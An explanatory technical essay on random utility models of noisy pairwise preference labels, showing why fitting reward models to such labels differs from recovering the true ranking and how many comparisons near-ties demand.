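# Random utility models of noisy preference labels: why predicting the labels is not the same as learning the true ranking

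## What is a random utility model, and how does it produce preference labels?

A random utility model (RUM) describes mathematically how people choose when they do not always choose the same way. The model gives every option a fixed score, its true utility, and adds random noise to that score each time a person chooses. The person then picks the option with the higher total. Usually that is the better option, but sometimes the noise reverses the order of the scores and the person picks the worse one. Psychologists built the first such models in the 1920s to measure sensations and opinions, and economists later used them to predict how people travel, where they live and what they buy.

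Developers of AI systems now use the same random utility model to learn from human judgements. A person sees two responses from a language model and picks the one they think is better, and this choice is recorded as a comparison label. The developer uses many such labels to fit a reward model, a learned function that scores responses, and then trains the language model to score well. The developer wants scores that follow the true utilities, but the labels come from noisy choices, so a reward model may predict the labels well without recovering the true ranking.

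### From a utility gap to a probability

Write x and x′ for two options and u(x) and u(x′) for their true utilities. In the version of the model that Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, adopt, a person acts on the noise-perturbed utility

ũ(x) = u(x) + ε(x),

where ε(x) is an independent random draw from a fixed distribution. The comparison label favours x′ if ũ(x′) is larger than ũ(x), and x if it is smaller. A coin flip settles exact ties, though with continuous noise these have probability zero.

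Suppose a prompt has three candidate responses, A, B and C, with true utilities 2.0, 1.0 and 0.9. A rater compares A with B, and the noise is −0.4 for A and +0.9 for B. The noisy utilities are then 1.6 and 1.9, so the label favours B, although A's true utility is 1.0 higher. With a new draw of noise, the same rater would probably prefer A.

How probable is that? The label favours x′ when

u(x′) + ε(x′) > u(x) + ε(x).

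Moving the random terms to one side and the fixed terms to the other gives

ε(x) − ε(x′) < u(x′) − u(x).

The right-hand side is the utility gap, a fixed number. The left-hand side is the difference of two noise terms. Let F(t) be the probability that this difference falls below t. Then

Pr(x′ preferred to x) = F(u(x′) − u(x)).

F, the link function, turns a utility gap into a probability. Batley (2007), in *On ordinal utility, cardinal utility, and random utility*, credits this argument to a 1963 paper by the economist Jacob Marschak and coauthors, who proved it for noise terms that are independent and share one distribution.

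When the two noise terms share a distribution, their difference is symmetric around zero. So F(t) + F(−t) = 1 and F(0) = 1/2, and if two options are equally good, each is expected to win half the labels. A better option wins more than half the time under the usual noise distributions. The flip probability, which is the chance that a label contradicts the true utilities, is F(−|gap|). It is just under one half for a near tie and shrinks towards zero as the gap grows.

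The formula depends only on the differences between utilities. Adding 10 to every utility changes no probability, and neither does doubling both the utilities and the noise, as Batley shows. The utilities 2.0, 1.0 and 0.9 are therefore meaningful only relative to the spread of the noise.

### Gumbel noise and Gaussian noise

The derivation does not specify the shape of F. The two standard choices are the Bradley-Terry model, in which F is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−t)), and the Thurstone-Mosteller model, in which F is the cumulative distribution function of a normal distribution.

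Bradley-Terry follows from Gumbel noise, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right, for which Pr(ε ≤ z) = exp(−e^(−z)). Call the utility gap g and hold the noise on x′ at some value z. Then x′ wins if the noise on x is below z + g, which has probability exp(−e^(−(z+g))). Weighting this by the density of the noise on x′ at z, which is e^(−z) exp(−e^(−z)), and integrating over all z gives

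Pr(x′ preferred to x) = ∫ e^(−z) exp(−e^(−z)(1 + e^(−g))) dz.

The substitution s = e^(−z) turns this into the integral of exp(−s(1 + e^(−g))) over s from 0 to infinity, which equals 1/(1 + e^(−g)), the logistic function of the gap g.

The economist Daniel McFadden reports a partial converse in *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976). If the noise terms are independent and identically distributed, they must be Gumbel for the logistic formula to hold in its general form, which also covers choices among more than two options. McFadden calls this distribution "Weibull". For choices between pairs alone, the noise need not be Gumbel, because other noise distributions also have logistic differences.

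If the noise terms are independent Gaussians, each with standard deviation σ, the difference between two of them is Gaussian with standard deviation √2·σ, so F(t) = Φ(t/(√2·σ)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

The table shows the three responses under both models. The Bradley-Terry column uses unit logistic noise, which comes from adding a standard Gumbel term to each response, and the Thurstone-Mosteller column adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 1.2 to each response.

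| Pair | Utility gap | Bradley-Terry probability that the first wins | Thurstone-Mosteller probability that the first wins | Flip probability (Bradley-Terry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.722 | 0.269 |
| A against C | 1.1 | 0.750 | 0.742 | 0.250 |
| B against C | 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.523 | 0.475 |

With the scales matched this way, the two curves differ by at most about one percentage point at every gap, so telling them apart takes a great many labels. The rows differ much more. A beats B in nearly three out of four comparisons, but B and C are nearly tied, and 47.5% of the labels on that pair contradict the true ranking.

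If a rater judges all three pairs with fresh noise each time, the chance that all three labels match the true order is 0.731 × 0.750 × 0.525, or about 29%. In another 19% of cases, the labels form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no assignment of scores can reproduce. If the rater instead draws the noise once and uses it to rank all three responses, cycles cannot arise.

### What the noise stands for

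The formula works the same way whatever the noise is, and its inventors had quite different things in mind.

For the psychologist Louis Thurstone it was fluctuating perception. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, published in 1927, began from the fact that an observer gives different answers about the same pair of stimuli on different occasions. The stimuli could be weights, shades of grey or samples of handwriting. Each one sets off a reaction in the observer, the "discriminal process", which varies around a most common value. The stimulus that produces the stronger reaction at that moment wins the comparison. Thurstone placed each stimulus on the scale at its most common reaction, the counterpart of true utility, and the general law reads

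S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂).

S₁ and S₂ are the scale values, σ₁ and σ₂ are the spreads of the two reactions, and r is the correlation between them. x₁₂ is the observed share of judgements in favour of the first stimulus, converted to standard normal units. In the simplest version, Case V, the spreads are equal and the correlation is zero, so the law reduces to S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142·x₁₂. If an observer prefers one handwriting sample 76% of the time, x₁₂ is about 0.707 and the samples lie 1.0 units apart. This calculation uses the Gaussian model above to infer scores from choices.

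The correlation term accounts for errors shared by both ratings, which the usual independence assumption leaves out. Thurstone noted that an observer in a generous mood may rate both samples a little too high, and this shared error cancels when the samples are compared. With r = 0.5, the standard deviation of the difference falls from 1.41σ to σ, so an observer judges a gap of one σ correctly 84% of the time instead of 76%. Contrast effects lower the correlation.

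No outside instrument can check judgements of handwriting or opinions, and Thurstone denied in *Three Psychophysical Laws* that there can be any objective criterion for the correctness of a single judgement. The proportions in the law measure only how often judgements agree. Similarly, true utility in a RUM is an assumption of the model, and a "wrong" label is wrong relative to that assumption.

The logistic formula has a separate origin. Ernst Zermelo used it in 1929 to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at it independently in 1952 as a statistical method for paired comparisons. They gave each option a positive worth v, so that the first option beats the second with probability v₁/(v₁ + v₂). Setting v = e^u recovers the logistic function of the utility gap. For A and B, the worths are 7.39 and 2.72, and 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72) is again 0.731. The formula needs no noise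 term and no assumption about where the inconsistency comes from.

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the same formula, for any number of options, from the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same when more options become available. McFadden illustrates the weakness of this axiom with a pony and two bicycles that differ only in colour and trim. Suppose people split evenly when offered any two of these. Luce's formula then gives each option a third of the choices when all three are offered. We would instead expect half the people to choose the pony and a quarter to choose each bicycle, because anyone who prefers the pony to the first bicycle will almost certainly prefer it to the second. The random parts of similar options' utilities are correlated, much like the correlated reactions in Thurstone's model.

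Marschak brought both lines of work into economics. In papers published in 1960, one of them with H. D. Block, Marschak treated utility as random and showed that every model of Luce's form can be derived from some random utility model. As Batley stresses, the randomness still belonged to a single person facing the same choice repeatedly. In *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, Davidson and Marschak (1958) had already noted that a theorist could treat such inconsistency as the subject's error, argue that the options were not really the same on both occasions, or count every reversal as indifference. They preferred to build the probabilities into the theory. In their terms, a person "stochastically prefers" a to b when the probability of choosing a over b lies strictly between one half and one.

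That definition leaves out choices that people always make the same way. Davidson and Marschak saw that such choices cause a problem if equal probabilities imply equal utility gaps. A person will always take six cents over five and $50,000 over nothing, so the extra cent would be worth as much as the $50,000. With a logistic or Gaussian F, no finite utility gap produces certainty, so a standard RUM suits comparisons in which either answer is possible.

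Even where the model fits, choices alone may not reveal why they vary. According to Lenfant's history of this period, *Probabilising the consumer* (2018), Marschak's main result was that two causes of seemingly random behaviour cannot be separated. A person may waver between two options because they lack information about them, or because they find them equally desirable.

McFadden attributed the randomness entirely to differences between people, rather than to variation within one person. The 1972 working paper *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* was part of the work that made the logistic model a practical tool of econometrics. An economist typically observes one choice from each of many people, along with a few measured facts such as fares and travel times. McFadden wrote utility as the sum of a mean part, which depends on the measured facts, and a random part,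 which reflects differences in tastes and perceptions across the population. Two commuters may face the same fare and the same journey, yet one takes the train and the other drives because of an unrecorded dislike of crowds. Each commuter is consistent, and the choice looks random only to the analyst. In Access Magazine, McFadden described a tipping point in the distribution of tastes at which people switch from one alternative to another.

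McFadden pointed out that one person who draws a new utility function for each choice produces the same choice probabilities as a random sample of people who each have a fixed one. But a flipped label means something different in each case. On Thurstone's account, a label for C over B is a momentary departure from the rater's usual judgement. On McFadden's, it may be right for the rater and contradict only the group average. Thurstone had already allowed for groups of judges, provided the group "is not split in some curious way with prejudices".

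### How learning from human feedback uses the model

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and each comparison yields one label. The developer then fits a reward model r under the Bradley-Terry assumption, by minimising the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))) summed over all the labels. The loss for a label is 0.313 if the reward model puts the winner one unit ahead, and 1.313 if it puts the loser one unit ahead. If raters prefer A to B in 73.1% of comparisons, the total loss is lowest when r(A) exceeds r(B) by 1.0, the true gap in the example. Finally, the developer trains a policy, here a language model that assigns probabilities to possible responses, to produce responses with high reward.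 A penalty on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, keeps the policy close to the model it started from. Unless the developer collects new comparisons during this step, the policy learns only from the reward model's scores.

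## Why is predicting the labels a different task from predicting the true ranking?

A reward model's label error is the share of pairs on which its choice differs from the recorded comparison label. Its ranking error is the share on which its choice differs from the order of the true utilities. A developer wants a low ranking error but can only measure label error, because nobody records true utilities.

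Take the responses A, B and C again, with true utilities 2.0, 1.0 and 0.9. Suppose the three pairs turn up equally often and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. A function that ranks A over B over C has a ranking error of zero. Its label error is 33.1%, the average of the three flip probabilities (26.9%, 25.0% and 47.5%). No function can have a lower expected error on fresh labels, however much data we fit it to.

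Ge and colleagues first target ranking error, which counts a mistake whenever the learned utility and the true utility order a randomly drawn pair differently. They remark that targeting the true utility instead of the noise-perturbed one "effectively constitutes a distributional shift". The learner trains on one distribution of labels and is tested on another. The remark is brief, and there are several kinds of distribution shift, with different consequences.

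### The pairs stay the same and the label probabilities change

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input does not. *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification* (Cai and Wei, 2019) gives the example of a diagnostic classifier built from clinical studies and then used on the general public. In posterior drift, the distribution of inputs stays the same but the probability of each label given the input changes. The paper's example is crowdsourcing, where a large crowd gives less accurate labels than a few experts would.

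In preference learning, the input is a pair of responses and the label is the winner. In the training data, A beats B with probability 0.731 and B beats C with probability 0.525. In the distribution that the developer cares about, both probabilities are 1. The pairs and their frequencies are the same in both, so this is posterior drift. (Covariate shift comes in later, when a policy trained on the reward model starts to produce responses unlike those the raters compared.)

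Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) labeled the same pairs of responses with and without noise in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold reward, the known scoring function that stands in for true utility in a simulation, was a reward model with 70 billion parameters. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and formed 300,000 pairs. In one version of the dataset, the response with the higher gold reward always wins. In the other, a Bradley-Terry draw decides each label. The two versions disagree on 33.6% of the pairs, so a function that reproduced the gold reward perfectly would have a label error of zero on the first version and 33.6% on the second.

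Random utility models can violate the assumptions of some of the existing theory of posterior drift. *A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation* (Scott, 2018) requires the noisy label probability to be a strictly increasing function of the clean one. In a RUM, the clean probability is 1 for both A over B and B over C, while the noisy probabilities are 0.731 and 0.525, so the noisy probability is not a function of the clean one. Cai and Wei drop that requirement in their formal model and instead require the noisy probability's distance from one half to be at least some constant times a power of the clean probability's distance from one half. In a RUM without exact ties, the clean distance is always one half, so the noisy probability would have to stay at least a fixed distance from one half on every pair, and near ties violate this.

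### The cost of misranking a pair

Consider one pair with flip probability p. A function that ranks the pair correctly disagrees with the label only when the noise has flipped it, which happens with probability p. A function that misranks the pair disagrees whenever the label is right, which happens with probability 1 − p. Misranking the pair therefore raises the expected label error on it by (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p. Averaging over pairs gives

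excess label error = average over all pairs of (1 − 2p) · [1 if the function misranks the pair, 0 if not].

The excess label error is the label error minus that of a function that ranks every pair correctly. Excess label error and ranking error both count the pairs that a function misranks, but ranking error gives every mistake a weight of 1, while excess label error gives less weight to mistakes on noisier pairs.

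The identity existed before it was used for preferences. Manwani and Sastry (2011) derive it in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization* for ordinary classifiers whose training labels flip with a probability that depends on the input. Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis (2008) give a similar identity in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* for items that are either good or bad, where the penalty for misranking two items is the difference between the items' probabilities of being good.

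Under Bradley-Terry with unit noise, the flip probability for a gap of size g is 1/(1 + e^g), so the weight is

1 − 2/(1 + e^g) = (e^g − 1)/(e^g + 1) = tanh(g/2).

The weight tanh(g/2) is close to g/2 for small gaps and levels off at 1 for large ones. It is 0.462 for A against B, 0.501 for A against C and 0.050 for B against C, so misranking A and B adds about nine times as much label error as misranking B and C. With Gaussian noise, the weight is erf(g/(2σ)), which behaves similarly.

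The table shows what this does to the six possible rankings of the three responses.

| Ranking, best first | Misranked pairs | Ranking error | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | none | 0 | 66.9% |
| A, C, B | B–C | 1/3 | 65.2% |
| B, A, C | A–B | 1/3 | 51.5% |
| C, A, B | A–C, B–C | 2/3 | 48.5% |
| B, C, A | A–B, A–C | 2/3 | 34.8% |
| C, B, A | all three | 1 | 33.1% |

Swapping B and C raises the ranking error from 0 to 1/3 but lowers label accuracy only from 66.9% to 65.2%. Swapping A and B produces the same ranking error but lowers label accuracy by more than 15 percentage points. A developer who sees only the last column would probably call the first two rankings about equally good.

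Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) show in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* that the error on clean labels can be recovered, up to a constant, by weighting each input's error on the noisy labels by 1/(1 − 2p), where p is the probability that the label is flipped. For the three pairs, these weights are about 2.2, 2.0 and 20, with the largest for B and C. But a developer would need the flip probabilities to apply the weights, and those depend on the utility gaps that the reward model has yet to learn.

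### Relative signal strength

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, treat learning from noisy labels as posterior drift and measure the drift separately at each input. Their measure is the relative signal strength. With two possible labels, write η for the clean probability of the first label and η̃ for the noisy one. The relative signal strength is

(η̃ − 1/2) / (η − 1/2),

or zero if this ratio is negative, which happens when the noisy labels favour the wrong answer. In a RUM, the clean probability of the better option is 1 and the noisy probability is 1 − p, so the ratio is (1/2 − p)/(1/2) = 1 − 2p. This is the weight from the identity above. A near tie has a relative signal strength close to zero, but the definition still covers it, and no lower limit has to hold across all pairs.

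Zhu and colleagues use this quantity in an oracle inequality, a bound that holds for any function, whatever method produced it. For preference pairs it reads as follows. For every threshold κ greater than zero,

ranking error ≤ (share of pairs with signal strength at most κ) + (excess label error)/κ.

The proof for this case splits the misranked pairs into those with signal strength at most κ and those above it. The first group's share of the data cannot exceed the share of all pairs with signal strength at most κ. Each pair in the second group adds more than κ to the excess label error, so their share cannot exceed the excess label error divided by κ. The sum of these two limits bounds the total share of misranked pairs for every κ, so one can choose the κ that makes it smallest.

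For the ranking A, C, B, the excess label error is 0.050/3, or about 0.0167. With κ just below 0.050, no pair falls in the weak group and the bound is 0.0167/0.050 = 1/3, which equals the actual ranking error. A larger κ of 0.4 puts the pair B and C in the weak group and raises the bound slightly to 1/3 + 0.042.

Menon and colleagues give a simpler bound, in which the ranking error is at most the excess label error divided by the smallest weight in the data. It also gives 1/3 here. But if a dataset contains pairs with gaps arbitrarily close to zero, the smallest weight goes to zero and the simpler bound becomes useless. The oracle inequality still works because it sets the weakest pairs aside and counts them all as possible mistakes.

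Suppose the utility gaps in a larger dataset are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect ranking then agrees with 67.5% of Bradley-Terry labels. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives the same figure for responses whose utilities have a standard deviation of 1. This looks like a mistake, because the gap between two independent utilities would then have a standard deviation of √2, and 72.5% of the labels would be correct.

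Suppose again that the gaps have standard deviation 1, and that a learned function agrees with 66.5% of the labels, one percentage point below the ceiling. It could be misranking anywhere from just over 1% of the pairs, if all its mistakes fall on those with the widest gaps, to 18%, if they all fall on those with the narrowest gaps (below about 0.23). The oracle inequality gives a somewhat looser upper limit of 25%.

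The worst-case ranking error also falls slowly, roughly with the square root of the excess label error, because a pair's weight is proportional to its gap when the gap is near zero. Cutting the excess from 1 percentage point to 0.01 percentage points reduces the worst case only from 18% to 1.8%. This is one reason near ties so strongly affect how many comparisons a learner needs.

### Why the shift can be harmless

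If every flip probability is below one half, every weight in the identity is positive. A function with zero excess label error then misranks none of the pairs that occur in the data, so its ranking error is also zero. A learner that can represent any ranking and has unlimited labels will therefore still find the true order by predicting the noisy labels as well as possible. It doesn't need to correct for noise or estimate the flip probabilities.

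Clémençon and colleagues make the argument for rankings. The best prediction for a pair is whichever item is more likely to win. If each item's observed value is a fixed function of the item plus independent noise that is symmetric around zero, the item with the higher fixed value is more likely to win. The best predictions for different pairs then form one consistent ranking, which a scoring function can reproduce. The same result holds for asymmetric noise if both noise terms are independent draws from one distribution, because their difference is then symmetric. The argument therefore covers the skewed Gumbel noise behind Bradley-Terry as well as Gaussian noise, though it can fail if the noise is skewed differently for different items.

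Results of this kind are called immunity results. Scott calls a performance measure immune to a shift if the best classifier is the same before and after it. Menon and colleagues prove that the ordinary error rate is immune when the flip probability depends on the input but not on which label is correct. A standard RUM meets that condition because its flip probability depends only on the size of the gap.

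Immunity can also help a lot in practice. Zhu and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10N, a set of small photographs in ten categories, labelled by people. In the noisiest version, 40.2% of the labels are wrong. They fitted a linear classifier to these labels as if they were correct, using image features from DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels. The classifier got 95.7% of the test images right. They conjecture that a wrong category is the most likely noisy label for no more than about 4% of images.

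Preference data is likely to be a harder case than image classification. Most photographs clearly show one thing, such as a ship or a frog, and the wrong labels can spread over nine other categories, so the right label can remain much more common than any other even when 40% of labels are wrong. A comparison has only one wrong answer, so when a pair's flip probability is 47.5%, the right label is only slightly more likely than the wrong one.

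Sun and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reward models. They point out that a reward model used to pick the best response only has to order the responses correctly, and they conclude that training it to agree with the annotators' labels also brings it into agreement with the true order. This conclusion is correct in the ideal case described above, but their theorem assumes that the model agrees with more than 85% of the noisy labels. In the running example, even a perfect ranking agrees with only 66.9%, and on the noisy labels of Aouad and colleagues the gold reward would reach 66.4%. The theorem does not apply to data this noisy, so the claim that the noise is harmless has to rest on the more general immunity argument.

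### When the reward model cannot rank every pair correctly

The immunity argument assumes that the learner can get every pair right. If it can't, it has to accept mistakes on some pairs to avoid mistakes on others, and label error and ranking error weight those mistakes differently. The function with the lowest label error may then differ from the one with the lowest ranking error, and more data will not remove the difference.

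Suppose a reward model's only input is the length of each response, so it can learn just two rules, "longer is better" and "shorter is better". There are three equally common prompts, each with one long and one short response. The longer response is better by 2.0 on the first prompt, and the shorter response is better by 0.2 on each of the other two.

"Shorter is better" ranks two of the three pairs correctly, so its ranking error is 1/3, compared with 2/3 for "longer is better." With Bradley-Terry labels, the longer response wins 88.1% of comparisons on the first prompt and 45.0% on each of the others, so "longer is better" agrees with 59.4% of the labels and "shorter is better" with 40.6%. The first pair, which has a wide utility gap, has a weight of 0.762, while the two near ties have a combined weight of 0.199. A learner with unlimited noisy labels will therefore choose "longer is better,"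 even though its ranking error is twice as high.

The usual logistic loss leads to the same choice. If the score is w for the long response and 0 for the short one, the loss is lowest at w = 0.38 with noisy labels and at w = −0.69 with clean ones, so the noise reverses the sign of w.

Manwani and Sastry found the same failure in ordinary classification. They prove that minimising errors on noisy labels also minimises errors on the true labels, even under uneven noise, if the function class contains a perfect classifier. Without one, this can fail. Their example has sixteen points that a curve can separate but a straight line cannot. The best line misclassifies two points. When one of these has a flip probability of 0.125 and three other points have flip probabilities of 0.4, a different line that misclassifies four points has the lower error on the noisy labels. Classifying the cleaner point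 correctly removes 0.75 expected errors on the noisy labels, while misclassifying the three noisier points adds only 0.2 each.

The positive results depend on which functions the learner can use. Menon and colleagues note that their equivalence holds for learners that can use any function but fails in general for linear ones. Zhu and colleagues obtain their guarantee for noise-ignorant training by assuming that the function class contains the best classifier for the noisy labels. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) does not make that assumption. It compares the classifier learned from noisy labels with the one learned from clean labels and shows that the gap in true error is at most 3ρ plus a term that vanishes with more data, where ρ is an upper limit on the sum of the two flip probabilities at any input. For the near ties in the length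 example, that sum is 0.90, so 3ρ is 2.7. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative when there are near ties.

A real reward model is a large neural network and can use far more than length, so a trade this crude is unlikely. But its size and training are still limited. Aouad and colleagues train models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters for one pass over labels from a model with 70 billion. The smaller models may not be able to reproduce the larger one's ranking on every pair.

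Even a function class that contains a perfect ranking may not be enough, because developers minimise the logistic loss and not the label error itself. Suppose that a reward model scores each response as w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × detail, and that three kinds of pair are equally common:

- One response is more accurate by one unit and equally detailed. It is better by 0.1.
- One response is more detailed by one unit and equally accurate. It is better by 0.1.
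- One response is more accurate by one unit but less detailed by one unit. It is better by 3.0.

Any weights with w₁ > w₂ > 0 rank all three kinds of pair correctly, and training on clean labels with the logistic loss leads to such weights. With unlimited Bradley-Terry labels, the loss is lowest at about w₁ = 0.78 and w₂ = −0.56. These weights incorrectly rank the less detailed response higher in the second kind of pair, because fitting the third kind requires a large difference between w₁ and w₂, and a negative w₂ helps to produce it while raising the loss on the near tie only slightly. If the true utilities had the same form as the reward model's scores, minimizing the logistic loss would recover them and the ranking would be correct.

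Whether such trades do any harm depends on what the scores are for. In the length example, a developer who uses the reward model to choose between the two responses loses 0.2 on each of two prompts under "longer is better", and 2.0 on one prompt under "shorter is better". "Longer is better" is therefore the better rule to use, despite its higher ranking error. Label error resembles lost utility here because the weight tanh(g/2) grows with the gap, but it stops doing so when the gaps are wide, because the weight never exceeds 1. Suppose instead that the longer response is better by 10 on the first prompt and the shorter one is better by 2 on each of the others. The weights are then 1.0 for the first pair and 1.52 for the other two together. "Shorter is better" now predicts the noisy labels better, but it gains a total of 4 units of utility on two prompts and loses 10 on the third.

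## How many noisy comparisons does it take to learn the true ranking?

A learner with unlimited labels can find the true ranking by predicting the labels, if it can represent that ranking. With a limited number of labels, its success depends mostly on near ties. A few comparisons are enough to rank two options with very different utilities, but each label on a near tie gives almost no information about which option is better.

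### Linear utilities and halfspaces

Ge and colleagues study this question for linear utilities. Each option x has m known features φ(x), with values between 0 and 1, and its true utility is the weighted sum u(x) = w·φ(x). The weights w are unknown, but they are nonnegative and add up to 1. The utility gap between options x′ and x is w·Δ, where Δ = φ(x′) − φ(x), so x′ is better exactly when w·Δ is positive.

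The equation w·Δ = 0 describes a hyperplane through the origin. Difference vectors on one side come from pairs in which x′ is better, and those on the other side come from pairs in which x is better. Each side is a halfspace, so learning to rank pairs under a linear utility amounts to learning a halfspace from labelled points.

Suppose the features are accuracy and detail, each scored from 0 to 1, with true weights 0.7 and 0.3, and a learner estimates the weights as 0.6 and 0.4. If response A is 0.2 less accurate than response B but 0.35 more detailed, A's true utility is 0.035 lower, but the learned weights put it 0.02 higher. The learner misranks only pairs whose difference vectors lie between the true hyperplane and the learned one. For these pairs, the true utility gap cannot exceed the error in the learned gap, which is at most 0.2 here. A linear function with nearly correct weights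 therefore misranks only pairs whose true utilities are close.

Ge and colleagues use the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning standard. For any distribution of pairs, the learner must reach a ranking error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Learning is efficient if the number of labels needed grows no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and m.

Theorem 1 of Ge and colleagues is that linear utilities are efficiently learnable from noise-free labels. A single clean label can be enough to rule out a wrong ranking. A candidate that misranks 1% of pairs has only a 5% chance of agreeing with all of 300 randomly drawn clean labels, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The number of labels needed also depends on the number of features, m, because the learner has infinitely many candidates to eliminate. Ge and colleagues give a bound of order (m + log(1/δ))/ε and cite work from 1989. The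 classical bound has an extra factor of log(1/ε), as Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues explain in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (2020). They prove that a support vector machine, which picks the separating hyperplane with the widest margin, achieves the bound without that factor. The bound in Theorem 1 is therefore correct, but its proof is much more recent than the citation suggests.

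### How many labels settle one pair?

No single noisy label can refute a ranking. The simplest remedy is to collect many labels on the same pair, each with fresh noise, and take the majority. If the flip probability is p, the majority is wrong only when the share of correct labels falls below its expected value by at least 1/2 − p. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent draws is likely to stray, puts the probability of this at no more than exp(−2n(1/2 − p)²) for n labels. Setting that to 5% gives

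n = ln(20) / (2(1/2 − p)²).

| Utility gap | Flip probability (Bradley-Terry) | Labels for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.9% | 10 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 28 |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 100 |
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 2,400 |
| 0.01 | 49.75% | 240,000 |

For small gaps g, 1/2 − p is about g/4 and the number of labels needed is about 24/g², so a gap one tenth as wide takes a hundred times as many labels. Hoeffding's inequality overestimates the count somewhat. An exact calculation gives 11 labels for a gap of 1 and about 1,080 for a gap of 0.1, but the count still scales as 1/g².

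A reward model can learn to rank one pair partly from labels on other pairs, because the same weights determine how it ranks them all. How much this helps depends on which pairs the data contains.

### Why no bound holds for every dataset

Theorem 2 of Ge and colleagues shows that linear utilities are not efficiently learnable if F is continuous at zero, as it is in the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone-Mosteller models. For a target ranking error ε, the proof sets t₀ = e^(−1/ε) and uses a dataset that compares only one pair, with a utility gap so small that the flip probability is within t₀ of one half. Ge and colleagues conclude that the learner needs at least on the order of 1/t₀ = e^(1/ε) labels, which is about 22,000 for ε = 0.1 and 485 million for ε = 0.05.

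The conclusion is right, but the proof needs one correction and an added condition on the choice of pair. Because the weights are never negative, a learner already knows the order of any pair in which one option scores higher on every feature. The pair must therefore involve a trade-off, such as a difference vector of (s, −s), where the better option depends on which feature has more weight.

The number of comparisons required in Theorem 2 grows like 1/t₀², not 1/t₀. This correction makes the problem harder, but the theorem still holds. The learner has to distinguish a coin that lands heads with probability 1/2 + t from one that lands heads with probability 1/2 − t. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two is about 8t² per toss, so by Pinsker's inequality the total variation distance between n tosses of one and n tosses of the other is at most about 2t√n. With fewer than about 1/(16t²)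 tosses, any rule for telling the coins apart has an error probability of at least 1/4 for one of them. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives a similar bound for a slightly different task, in which distinguishing a coin with heads probability (1 + b)/2 from a fair one takes more than 1/(4b²) tosses.

The theorem rules out efficient learning, but the same construction rules out PAC learning altogether. The argument does not require t₀ to equal e^(−1/ε), so for any number of labels n, we can choose a gap t small enough that 1/(16t²) exceeds n. Since the dataset contains only one pair, the ranking error is either 0 or 1, and for one of the two possible orders it is 1 with probability at least 1/4. So no finite number of labels is enough for every distribution of pairs, even if the learner is allowed to misrank 99% of them.

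In their slides on the paper, Ge and colleagues attribute the impossibility to the lack of any restriction on the data distribution. It also depends on choosing ranking error as the target. *Risk bounds for statistical learning* (Massart and Nédélec, 2006) reviews a bound on excess label error that needs no restriction on the pairs or the flip probabilities. If the best classifier belongs to the learner's class, the classifier that disagrees with the fewest training labels has an expected excess label error of at most a constant times √(V/n). V is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible the class is and equals the number of features for halfspaces through the origin. On the dataset from Theorem 2, misranking the pair raises label error by only 2t₀, so a learner can predict the labels almost as well as possible without learning which option is better.

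### How many labels are enough when near ties are rare

To get a positive result for ranking error, Ge and colleagues limit how often near ties occur. They use the Tsybakov noise condition, which in the terms of preference learning reads

Pr(flip probability ≥ 1/2 − t) ≤ A·t^(α/(1−α)) for all t between 0 and 1/2.

A is a positive constant and α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0, the condition restricts nothing. As α approaches 1, pairs with flip probabilities close to one half become extremely rare. (Statisticians sometimes write α for the whole exponent, as Audibert and Tsybakov (2007) do in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*.)

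Theorem 4 then states that linear utilities are efficiently learnable if the features have a "well-behaved" distribution and the inverse of F satisfies a polynomial bound. In a well-behaved distribution, the data isn't concentrated at one point, there are no gaps near the origin, and extreme values are exponentially rare. Proposition 5 is meant to show that Bradley-Terry satisfies the polynomial bound, using the inequality F⁻¹(x) ≤ 4x − 2 for x between 0 and 1/2. But both sides are negative below x = 1/2, and the proof of Theorem 4 makes a sign error by using F⁻¹(1/2 − t) as an upper limit on the size of a utility gap, which cannot be negative.

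The condition is easy to derive directly. The Bradley-Terry flip probability for a gap g, 1/(1 + e^|g|), is at least 1/2 − t exactly when

|g| ≤ ln((1 + 2t)/(1 − 2t)).

For t up to 1/4, the right-hand side is at most 4.4t. If the probability density of the utility gaps never exceeds c, the share of pairs with gaps this small is at most 2c × 4.4t = 8.8ct. For t above 1/4, the share is at most 1, which is less than 4t. The Tsybakov condition therefore holds with an exponent of 1 and A equal to the larger of 8.8c and 4, which gives α = 1/2. *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression* (Hsu and Mazumdar, 2023) states the same value for logistic labels and normally distributed inputs. Gaussian noise also gives α = 1/2, because its F has a positive slope where it equals one half.

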